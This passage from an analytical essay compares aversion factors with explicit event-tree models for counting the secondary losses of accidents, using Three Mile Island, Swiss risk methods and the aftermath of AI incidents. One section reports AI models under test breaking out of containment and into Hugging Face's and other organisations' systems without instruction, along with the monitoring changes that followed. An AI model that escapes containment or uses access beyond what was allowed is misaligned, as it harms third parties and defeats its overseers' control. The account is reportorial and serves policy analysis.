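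### What the reaction to Three Mile Island gained

Reactions can also save lives, and an analyst who counts their costs must subtract these benefits. Three Mile Island is the best-documented example. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how the US nuclear industry transformed its safety standards after the accident. The title refers to industry leaders' belief that a disaster at any one plant could ruin the whole industry.

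Within months of the Three Mile Island accident, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980, every US utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined. INPO inspects its members' plants, accredits their training and circulates reports of faults. It also relies on embarrassment, and Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a yearly closed meeting where the chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst.

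According to INPO's own figures, in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s. By about 2007 most plants had none, and the worker accident rate had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level.

Independent researchers found an improvement too. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) studied unplanned outages at 47 US plants from 1976 to 1991. Most of these outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts heavy stress on equipment. Their data imply one unplanned outage for every 36 days of operation in 1976–79, every 49 days in 1980–85, and every 87 days in 1986–91.

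David and colleagues adjusted for how recently each plant had been refuelled or repaired, and found that most of the reduction in risk came after 1985. The reduction was concentrated in plants that had been among the worst, and most of the others did not improve significantly. This is encouraging, since the worst plants were probably the most likely to have a serious accident. The delay is plausible because training takes time. The industry had only 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988.

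However, the study cannot separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC, which tightened its rules and inspections over the same years. The last period also began just before Chernobyl, which may have made operators more careful. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade body, attributes later improvements to both organisations and the utilities' own safety culture. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces that culture to the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to identify faults at particular plants.

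The US has not had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, but the reaction to that accident may not deserve all the credit, because the accident may have been partly bad luck. US reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years before it happened. At a rate of one meltdown per 400 reactor-years, about 100 reactors running for the 47 years since would have had around 12. But that rate is based on a single accident. If the true rate had always been one per 4,000 reactor-years, there would have been about a 10% chance of an accident by 1979 and a 31% chance of none since.

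The savings from fewer shutdowns are easier to estimate. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. The NRC counted about 50 unplanned shutdowns among roughly 104 reactors in 2007, or about one for every two reactors. At that cost, a drop from six shutdowns per reactor each year to one every two years would save about $5.7 billion a year across 104 reactors.

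The two rounds of safety changes after Three Mile Island were expected to cost up to $4.5 billion in 1980, or about $18 billion at today's prices. If the reaction to the accident caused only a fifth of the fall in shutdowns, the savings would repay that cost in about 16 years, even if the reaction prevented no meltdowns. The $10 million figure comes from an organisation with an interest in a high estimate, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the licensing halt. But it shows that an analyst who treated the safety changes purely as a loss could be badly wrong.

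Fear of public reaction also made the utilities cooperate. If the government had persuaded everyone to dismiss Three Mile Island, the owners of well-run plants would have had less reason to pressure the owners of badly run ones. This weakens the case for reducing every reaction as far as possible.

New companies with no plants to lose may feel that pressure less. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a US government programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, although another hoped to join. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit because nobody knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

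## Adding secondary consequences to a risk calculation

An analyst who has decided which secondary losses to count can add them to the calculation in two ways. The first is to multiply the deaths in each possible accident by an aversion factor, which rises with the death toll. The second, explicit modelling, is to estimate each secondary loss and its probability separately and count every death as one. The argument's fifth premise, that a weight on the death toll is a good way to count secondary losses, holds only if the first method counts them about as well as the second.

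### Aversion factors in Switzerland

With an aversion factor, the yearly risk from a plant or a railway is

R = Σ p × N × φ(N),

where the sum covers every accident that could happen, p is an accident's yearly probability, N is its death toll and φ(N) is the factor. If φ is always 1, R is simply the expected number of deaths per year. A power weight is the special case φ(N) = N^(alpha − 1), so squaring the death toll means using a factor of 100 for an accident that kills 100 people.

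Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection, known by its German initials BABS, has used such factors for national planning. BABS's *KATARISK*, a risk assessment from 2003, sorts events into five classes, from everyday accidents to the worst disasters, and multiplies their damage by 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100. The factors changed the picture of Swiss risks considerably:

| Hazard | Yearly risk without factors (million francs) | Yearly risk with factors (million francs) |
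| --- | --- | --- |
| Road accidents | 12,203 | 12,203 |
| Epidemics | 2,010 | 7,751 |
| Rail accidents | 356 | 374 |
| Floods | 275 | 2,560 |
| Earthquakes | 212 | 7,460 |
| Nuclear accidents | 118 | 1,546 |
| All hazards studied | 25,731 | 48,190 |

Road accidents are 58 times as serious as earthquakes without the factors, but only 1.6 times as serious with them. The factors also raise disasters' share of the total from 6% to half. BABS treated the weighted figures as the proper basis for deciding how large the civil protection system should be.

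Yet nobody had examined the factors in depth, as Bohnenblust, Holthausen and Merz noted in *Risikoaversion* (2008), a report commissioned by BABS and the Swiss natural hazards platform. They proposed a new factor with three separate parts. The first represents extra damage, because a disaster disrupts more of the economy and costs disproportionately more to recover from. The second covers uncertainty about how often large accidents happen and how many people they kill. The third is for aversion in the narrow sense, a special duty to avoid catastrophes. People had usually combined these three grounds for extra weight in a single exponent.

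| Deaths | Extra damage | Uncertainty | Aversion | Combined factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 15.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.15 | 3.2 | 26.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 49.9 |

Only the extra damage column is based on the argument from secondary consequences. An analyst who accepted that argument but rejected the other two grounds would weight an accident with 100 deaths by a factor of 2.5, not 6.8.

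Up to 100 deaths, the values in the extra damage column nearly match the death toll raised to the power of 1.2, the exponent that US reactor safety advisers had suggested in 1980. Above 100 deaths, they grow more slowly. The match below 100 deaths only weakly supports either figure, because Bohnenblust and colleagues used earlier factors as a guide, and one of the factors they had collected bears Okrent's name. They based the column partly on past events, but say the numbers rest largely on their own judgement. They thought a well-informed group representing the public should ideally decide how much aversion to include, but considered that too laborious and chose the values themselves.

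They also looked for hidden extra weight in Swiss standards for tunnels, floods and earthquakes, and found none that they could measure.

The national risk analysis no longer multiplies by a factor. BABS's *Methode zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026) describes simply adding up the different kinds of damage, and mentions aversion only as something to consider when interpreting the results.

### Tracing what follows an accident

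In 1984, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff rejected every function of the death toll and recommended models that set out the important events and losses likely to follow an accident. Plattner (2004) made a related criticism in *An integrative model of natural hazard risk evaluation*. The natural hazard methods then in use based aversion on direct damage alone, and Plattner wanted analysts to also include indirect effects, such as the cost of new laws and of psychological support for the people affected.

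An event tree is a simple way to include secondary consequences. The analyst lists what could happen at each step after the accident, gives each possibility a probability, and multiplies the probabilities along each branch. Suppose an accident at a chemical plant kills two people and has a 20% chance of alarming the public. If the public is alarmed, the regulator is equally likely to close all similar plants for a year, at a cost of $10 billion, or to order inspections, at a cost of $100 million. If the public stays calm, there is a 5% chance that the regulator closes the plants; otherwise it orders inspections.

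| Public reaction | Official response | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | Closure | 10% | $10 billion | $1,000 million |
| Alarm | Inspections | 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
| Calm | Closure | 4% | $10 billion | $400 million |
| Calm | Inspections | 76% | $100 million | $76 million |
| Total | | 100% | | $1,486 million |

The expected secondary cost is about $1.5 billion, and the two deaths add $20 million at $10 million each. Nearly all of the expected cost comes from the 14% chance of a closure, although a round of inspections is by far the most likely outcome.

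A real tree would have more steps, which could include what passengers or customers do instead, how long a closure lasts, and whether regulators in other countries copy it. It should also subtract benefits, such as the accidents that inspections prevent. An analyst who thinks some losses from overreaction should not count can leave them out, and anyone who disagrees can see which ones are missing.

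### Two accidents compared

The two methods can rank the same accidents in opposite orders. In this invented example, accident X kills two people and leads to $10 billion of secondary costs, while accident Y kills 100 and leads to $0.2 billion. Each accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and each death counts as a $10 million loss.

| | Accident X | Accident Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
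| Deaths | 2 | 100 |
| Deaths squared | 4 | 10,000 |
| Value of the deaths | $0.02 billion | $1 billion |
| Secondary cost | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Total cost | $10.02 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Expected cost per year | $10.02 million | $1.2 million |

Squaring the deaths makes Y 2,500 times as serious as X, whereas adding up the costs makes X about eight times as serious as Y. A regulator who squared the deaths would spend almost everything on preventing Y.

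Any formula in which more deaths always count for more will rank Y as more serious than X, even if the factor rises less steeply. The combined factor that Bohnenblust and colleagues proposed would make Y more than 200 times as serious, and a plain count of deaths would make it 50 times as serious. To reproduce the total costs, the analyst would have to multiply the deaths in X by 501 and those in Y by 1.2, so the factor would need to fall as the death toll rises.

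But the example assumes the analyst knows in advance what each accident will lead to. If X had only a 10% chance of setting off the $10 billion loss, its expected total would be $1.02 billion per accident, slightly less than Y's. X is more serious than Y only if that chance exceeds about 12%. X resembles Hatfield, and before October 2000 few people would have given a derailment with four deaths a 12% chance of disrupting the whole British railway for months.

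### Explicit models in use

The current Swiss method is an example of explicit modelling, though it does not use a full event tree. For each hazard, BABS describes one severe but plausible scenario. Between six and 25 experts then meet to estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do, as measured by 12 indicators. These include deaths, people who need shelter, damaged ecosystems, lost output, shortages of essential goods, harm to the country's reputation and loss of trust in the state. The latest update involved 265 experts.

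For most indicators, the experts write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's, so that the first speaker does not influence the rest. Those with the highest and lowest figures explain their reasons first, and the group then tries to agree on a value. If it can't, the moderators choose a middle one. The experts count only what would not have happened without the event. For a heatwave, for example, they subtract the deaths from dehydration that occur in an ordinary summer.

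BABS then converts each kind of damage into money. Here is how its prices would apply to an invented chemical accident:

| Damage | Price | Value (million francs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 deaths | 7.4 million francs each | 148 |
| 5,000 people in temporary housing for 10 days | 250 francs per person per day | 12.5 |
| 100,000 people without drinking water for 3 days | 500 francs per person per day | 150 |
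| Loss of trust in the state, class 4 of 8 | Fixed amount for the class | 870 |
| Total | | 1,180.5 |

Deaths make up about an eighth of the total and the loss of trust almost three-quarters. A reader who thinks trust matters less can see its share and recalculate. With an aversion factor, the reader would see only a single multiplier that already included the assumption about trust.

For deliberate attacks, the experts rate how plausible a scenario is on a scale from 1 to 5 instead of estimating its probability. Multiplying a plausibility rating by a cost doesn't give an expected loss, so the method shows how bad an attack would be but not how much to spend on preventing it.

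Giesecke and colleagues (2012) put people's reactions into an economic model more directly. They studied a hypothetical attack on central Los Angeles with a device that spreads radioactive material. In a national survey, they asked people how they would behave afterwards. They combined the answers with earlier research on stigmatised property to estimate the extra pay workers would want, the extra return investors would want, and the discount customers would expect on goods from the area. The model then calculated how these changes would affect the regional economy.

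The attack destroyed few buildings and killed few people, and most of its immediate cost came from businesses that had to stop work. But the effects of fear could last for years and reduced regional output much more than the immediate disruption did. This supports the idea that society-imposed losses can exceed all other losses, at least for a hazard that people dread as much as radiation.

The result depends on people correctly predicting how they would react to an attack that has never happened. Workers who say in a survey that they would demand much higher wages might accept less when they needed the income. The model also covered only the region's economy, so it would count business that moved to other states as a loss.

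### What a factor hides

Faber, Schubert and Baker object to aversion factors partly because they are opaque. A reader cannot tell from a factor of 6.8 whether its author was worried about lost trade, bad data or the horror of many deaths at once. Splitting the factor into parts, as Bohnenblust and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but the extra damage column still combines every possible secondary loss in one number. Limit lines on a frequency chart are even more opaque. Plattner pointed out that it is often unclear whether a line includes aversion, or how much.

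An aversion factor also cannot show which safety measures would help. In the chemical plant example, suppose the regulator prepares an inspection plan for telling dangerous plants from safe ones, and that it halves the chance of a closure whether or not the public is alarmed. The expected secondary cost in the event tree falls from $1,486 million to $793 million. A public information campaign that halves the chance of alarm is worth considerably less, because it reduces the cost to only about $1,040 million. Neither measure prevents accidents or reduces the deaths they cause, so both would have zero value in a calculation based on deaths and an aversion factor.

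Their third objection is that the result depends on where the analyst draws the borders of the system. Suppose an earthquake kills 100 people in each of ten Swiss cantons. If each canton applies the combined factor of 6.75 to its own deaths, the weighted total is 6,750. If the federal government treats the same earthquake as one event with 1,000 deaths, the factor is 15.3 and the total is 15,300, more than twice as high. An explicit model has borders too, as Los Angeles illustrates, but it makes the losses outside them easier to identify and add.

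Faber, Schubert and Baker accept that a factor can be useful as a first approximation if someone has calibrated it to match losses from past events. Bohnenblust and colleagues similarly say that no single factor can be correct for every hazard, but that a factor for one kind of hazard can be a reasonable approximation. A canton with 500 avalanche slopes can hardly build an event tree for each one. If avalanches of a given size usually lead to similar road closures and lost bookings, a calibrated factor may rank the slopes well enough.

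This defence works best for event-imposed losses, because a blocked road causes much the same delays each time. Society-imposed losses are much harder to predict from the death toll. Hatfield killed four people and Ladbroke Grove 31, yet only Hatfield led to speed restrictions across the country. Even a good calibration would give only the average loss for each death toll, and that average would justify a rising factor only if secondary losses grow faster than deaths.

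For hazards such as floods, which kill few people but destroy a lot of property, Bohnenblust and colleagues suggest basing the factor on total damage in francs instead of deaths. That would include some large losses that a death count misses, but it would not help with accident X, whose direct damage is small however one measures it.

### Guesses and missing branches

Explicit models have serious weaknesses of their own. An analyst usually has to guess the probabilities, because few accidents are similar enough to provide a rate. The 20% chance of public alarm in the event tree was invented. Two reasonable analysts could easily choose 5% and 50% instead, which would make the expected secondary cost about $0.8 billion and $2.8 billion respectively.

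The prices can be as uncertain as the probabilities. In the Swiss method, each class of lost trust costs about three times as much as the one below it. If the experts had put the invented chemical accident one class lower, its total cost would have been 580 million francs, and one class higher would have made it 3 billion. The difference between classes 4 and 5 is valued the same as 247 deaths, yet the choice between them depends on how the experts interpret a verbal description. The total of 1,180.5 million francs therefore looks far more exact than it is. BABS acknowledges this problem and publishes the damage to each indicator as a class rather than a figure.

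The most important branch may also be missing. Suppose the chemical accident had a 1% chance of ending the industry permanently, at a cost of $200 billion. That branch would add $2 billion to the expected cost, more than all the others combined, but an analyst who had never seen it happen might not think to include it. BABS leaves out the most extreme scenarios because their potential damage could dominate the priorities without helping anyone prepare. Its results therefore do not measure the whole risk from a hazard, although the omission may be sensible for planning shelters and ambulances.

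Explicit models are also easier to skew in a particular case. After Three Mile Island, the industry forecast that lost nuclear capacity would cost up to $500 billion in fuel, an explicit estimate that rested on doubtful assumptions about oil. An operator who opposes a closure can add costly consequences to the model, and a campaigner can add different ones. A fixed factor at least treats every project alike, and nobody can adjust it for one accident without changing it for all the others.

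Still, these weaknesses are not good reasons to prefer a factor, because choosing 2.5 for an accident with 100 deaths also requires a guess about what will follow, and that one guess covers every hazard. An analyst who builds a tree can test each assumption and may find that it hardly affects the decision. For example, a regulator choosing between X and Y needs to know only whether the probability of the $10 billion loss is above 12%.

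Another option is to calculate the expected damage from small, medium and large events separately instead of as a single total. Bohnenblust and colleagues describe a method by Haimes that does this and compares each figure with the cost of a safety measure. Decision-makers can then see whether a measure mainly prevents disasters and decide how much extra that is worth. The method does not estimate secondary losses, but it keeps a guess about them from being hidden in the total.

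### Counting the same loss twice

An analyst who uses both an extra damage factor and an event tree will usually count some losses twice. Suppose an accident causes 100 deaths, valued at $1 billion. An extra damage factor of 2.5 raises this to $2.5 billion, which implies $1.5 billion of secondary losses. If an event tree also puts these losses at $1.5 billion, the correct total is $2.5 billion by either method. Multiplying the value of the deaths by 2.5 and then adding the tree's $1.5 billion gives $4 billion. Adding the tree's losses first and multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives $6.25 billion.

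The *KATARISK* factors could cause this second kind of error because they multiplied all five types of damage, not just deaths. If a type of damage already included some of an event's later losses, the factor multiplied those losses too.

Bohnenblust and colleagues say the extra damage factor should grow with the importance of the indirect losses that the other figures don't include. The factor should therefore shrink as the model becomes more complete. If the event tree covers $0.9 billion of the $1.5 billion, a factor of 1.6 on the deaths would account for the remaining $0.6 billion, and the total would again be $2.5 billion. If the tree covers everything, the factor should be 1.

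The parts of the factor for uncertainty and aversion do not represent secondary losses, so an analyst could still multiply by them after modelling every such loss. But a tree that includes unusually bad outcomes already accounts for some of the uncertainty, and surveys give little support for aversion to many deaths at once. Using the full factor of 6.8 with a detailed model would therefore be very hard to justify.

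An explicit model can also count a loss twice even without a factor that gives large accidents extra weight. BABS has rules against this. For instance, it counts the cost of running emergency shelters as a response cost, and its indicator for people who need shelter covers only their hardship. Double counting is harder to avoid with its indicator for loss of trust, because other indicators may already include much of the harm that distrust causes. The price for lost trust should then cover only the remaining harm, which a panel of experts choosing among eight classes will find very difficult to separate.

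## What AI accidents and failures have set off so far

To draw an event tree for an AI accident, an analyst needs to know how often such accidents alarm the public and how often new rules follow. The best count so far is in *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which looked at the aftermath of 1,060 AI incidents and found that very little happened after most of them.

### What followed 1,060 incidents

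The incidents are all the complete entries that the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI failures and controversies, had received before December 2024.

| What followed | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public statement by whoever was responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Fines, charges or other penalties | 114 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
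| New law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| End of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

The "new law or policy" row includes companies' internal rules, such as TikTok's decision to provide its privacy policy in Dutch. Governments and regulators played a leading role in 54 of the 79 changes, or about 5% of all incidents.

Volunteers compile the repository mainly from news stories, so it leaves out failures that no journalist noticed. The shares for all AI failures are therefore probably lower still. But the counts may also miss some responses, because parliaments can take years to respond and companies often make changes without announcing them.

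The researchers used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to classify the incidents. Its classifications matched those of human coders on 87% of the actions in a sample of 200 incidents, but even a low error rate can inflate the count of a rare outcome. Suppose 60 of the 1,060 incidents led to a new law or policy. A model that correctly flagged 50 of those and wrongly flagged 3% of the other 1,000 would flag 80 incidents in total, 30 of them wrongly.

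The study also doesn't sort incidents by how much harm they did, so it can't show whether worse ones provoke stronger reactions. Many were minor, such as a photo filter that critics called racist. The 7% figure is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a serious AI accident would lead to, much as the average unplanned reactor shutdown would be for predicting the aftermath of a meltdown.

### The Hugging Face incident

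In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Nobody was hurt, and the damage seems to have been limited, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Because nobody died, every power weight would give the incident a score of zero.

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed a hacking attack, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. The next day, Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some AI security experts had predicted governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives.

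The bill would require developers of the most expensive AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. But the bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test, and one of the models was an unreleased prototype. California's frontier AI law, in force since January, had a similar gap. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes this kind of evaluation and requires companies to report only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic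 harm.

Official scrutiny took longer. On 30 July, Branch (2026) complained in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that neither Congress nor the executive had responded in any significant way. In August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. A Republican-led Senate investigation followed in September, as Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September. The day before the hearing, a non-profit sued for an injunction to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

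The Hugging Face incident also led OpenAI's rivals to look for similar problems. Anthropic checked its past tests and found that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, in some cases as early as April. Meta disclosed a case of its own. Without the incident, these discoveries might have come much later or not at all.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and describes the company's response. OpenAI paused one stage of training for the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It isolated its test systems more strictly and extended automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to more of its training and testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is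 false.

OpenAI says this work brought significant costs and delays, but it gives no figure. Some of that money and time went into making testing safer, so not all of it should be counted as harm from the incident. The company also attributes the stronger safeguards partly to the capabilities of its next model, Astra, which would have required some of them anyway.

### Opinion before and after

Public opinion hardly changed between March and September 2026. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figures at 53% and 34%. The two-point change is well within the sampling error of the March poll, which surveyed about 1,400 people.

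Other polls also fit this pattern, but less clearly. A June survey found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported a figure of 64% from an October AP-NORC poll, but the two surveys may not have asked the same question. The September Quinnipiac poll also found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This sounds like a reaction to rogue agents, but we can't tell without an earlier answer to the same question.

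Opinion had already turned against AI before July. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares surveys by the Pew Research Center. In 2021, people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one. In June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. The reaction to the incident came mostly from institutions. The incident may have caused a brief alarm that faded before September, or it may have made politicians and companies act on worries the public already had.

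### What had become law by December

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law in response to the incident, and the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

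California enacted two laws in September that set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. But legislators had introduced both bills early in 2025, well before the break-in. The White House chose a voluntary accord, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside auditors.

The proposals became more ambitious. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious federal bills, all of which would create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Another, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft from June, before the Hugging Face incident, but Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, described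 an attempt in August to add rules on containing models because of the incident.

How much of this the incident caused is about as hard to determine as Three Mile Island's effect on reactor orders. US policy had started to change in April, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials. In June, without an accident to prompt it, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models for two weeks. Then in September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, and companies disclosed further break-ins by their models, including some at government websites. OpenAI paused training its most capable models on 25 September, after those disclosures. The Kill Switch Act, the subpoena and Anthropic's review of its tests can fairly be attributed to the Hugging Face incident, but the accord and the December bills had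 several causes.

### Was it only a control failure?

Law professor Kate Klonick argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that people misread the incident. In her account, OpenAI lowered its own safeguards for the test, built a container that failed, and then described the result as evidence of how capable its models were. She argues that the apology also served as an advertisement while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Klonick quotes Dan Guido, a security specialist, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

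Klonick worries that a mistaken account of what went wrong will lead to the wrong law. A kill switch looks like the answer if the problem is a machine too powerful to contain, but if a company cut corners, Congress should require incident reports, independent audits of testing, and compensation for third parties.

OpenAI's own investigation, released four weeks later, supports much of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff had noticed warning signs in May and June and did not stop the tests. The company also found that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

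However, carelessness at OpenAI doesn't explain why Anthropic and Meta found similar cases. An accident can also be informative even if its cause is ordinary, since Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve. The dispute is about the incident's signal value, that is, whether it is evidence about one company or about everyone who tests such models. The other companies' disclosures favour the second reading. They don't favour a kill switch, and the remedies Klonick wanted are closer to the December bills than to the bill Lieu and Moran introduced in July.

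### Uber and Cruise

Self-driving cars have a longer record. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator was streaming a television programme on a phone instead of watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the operator, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight.

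Arizona's governor suspended only Uber's tests. Uber stopped all testing for about nine months and closed its Arizona operation, which employed about 300 people. It transferred its self-driving business to a rival, Aurora, in a deal announced in December 2020. Toyota and Nvidia briefly paused their road tests. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a commercial taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs before the end of 2018.

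The public did become more wary of the whole technology. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of US drivers who would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, and was still 71% in early 2019. But the share had been 78% in early 2017, so it could change this much without a death.

The second case began on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging.

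After the accident, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Most of that money was spent before the accident, so the accident can't have caused that spending. Cruise was also losing more than $1 billion a year and might have closed anyway.

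Waymo kept its permits. California allowed it to expand to Los Angeles five months after the accident, and by April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. The share of drivers who feared self-driving cars was 68% early in 2023 and 66% a year later.

In both cases the company responsible was hurt far more than the rest of the industry. Waymo probably gained some of what Cruise lost, as when passengers switch airlines after a small crash. California could also punish Cruise alone because it gives each company its own permit, and officials who can suspend one company have less reason to stop them all.

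### Grok and the European ban

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

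Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator and the European Commission opened investigations into X, and the company restricted the tool. These measures applied only to Musk's companies, but the European Union then banned nudification apps from any maker. The ban took effect in December 2026, less than a year after the scandal (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

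The European ban is the clearest case here of a failure at one company leading to a binding law for a whole industry, although the Grok scandal was not the only reason for it. Taiwan and South Korea had already passed laws against sexual deepfakes, and in May 2025 the United States had made it a crime to publish them. The British government announced plans to ban nudification apps shortly before the scandal. The EU could also move quickly because it was already amending its AI Act. Without the scandal, the European ban would probably have come later or been weaker.

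The ban has little effect on most AI companies, since few of them want to sell such tools. The amendment that contains it also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The industry as a whole may well have gained more from the delay than it lost from the ban.

### The school in Minab

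AI's role is least clear in the deadliest case by far, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

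The accidents and failures seem to have brought AI companies mainly questions and bad publicity. The US government's harshest action against an AI company over military work had a different cause. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. That dispute put pressure on Anthropic to accept fewer limits on how the military used its model.

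Any formula based on the death toll would rank the Minab strike far above the other cases, yet it has had the least visible effect on the AI industry. A wartime strike is not an ordinary accident, and much of the anger falls on the governments fighting the war. The effect on the industry could grow if the Pentagon finds that software was to blame.

### Judging every AI by one

Psychologists have tested whether one system's failure lowers people's opinion of others. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants in total. People read about an AI system or a human official making a mistake in a public service, such as allocating benefits, and then judged how likely another AI system or another official was to make a mistake.

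Participants generalised more from one AI to another than from one official to another. The researchers call this algorithmic transference, and attribute it to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. That belief is sometimes correct, because two agencies may have bought the same software, in which case a failure at one is good evidence about the other. Two officials in different offices have much less in common.

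*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments on moral judgements. In the first, 720 people read about a chatbot or a human assistant, which in some versions behaved immorally. The immoral behaviour made participants think worse of that assistant and of all assistants of the same kind, but the effect was no stronger for chatbots than for humans. In the second, with 684 people, the researchers gave the assistant a name and described it simply as an AI or a human. One AI's immoral behaviour still made participants think worse of AIs in general, but one human's no longer made them think worse of other humans.

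Both papers found that blame for one AI system spreads to others, but the evidence that it spreads further than it does among people is mixed. Participants also gave their opinions just after reading a short description, and risked nothing by being harsh. Passengers in San Francisco had better information and a real choice, and many were soon riding with Waymo. An opinion about AI in general may matter more to a voter than to a customer who can compare two companies.

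### Why some reactions spread

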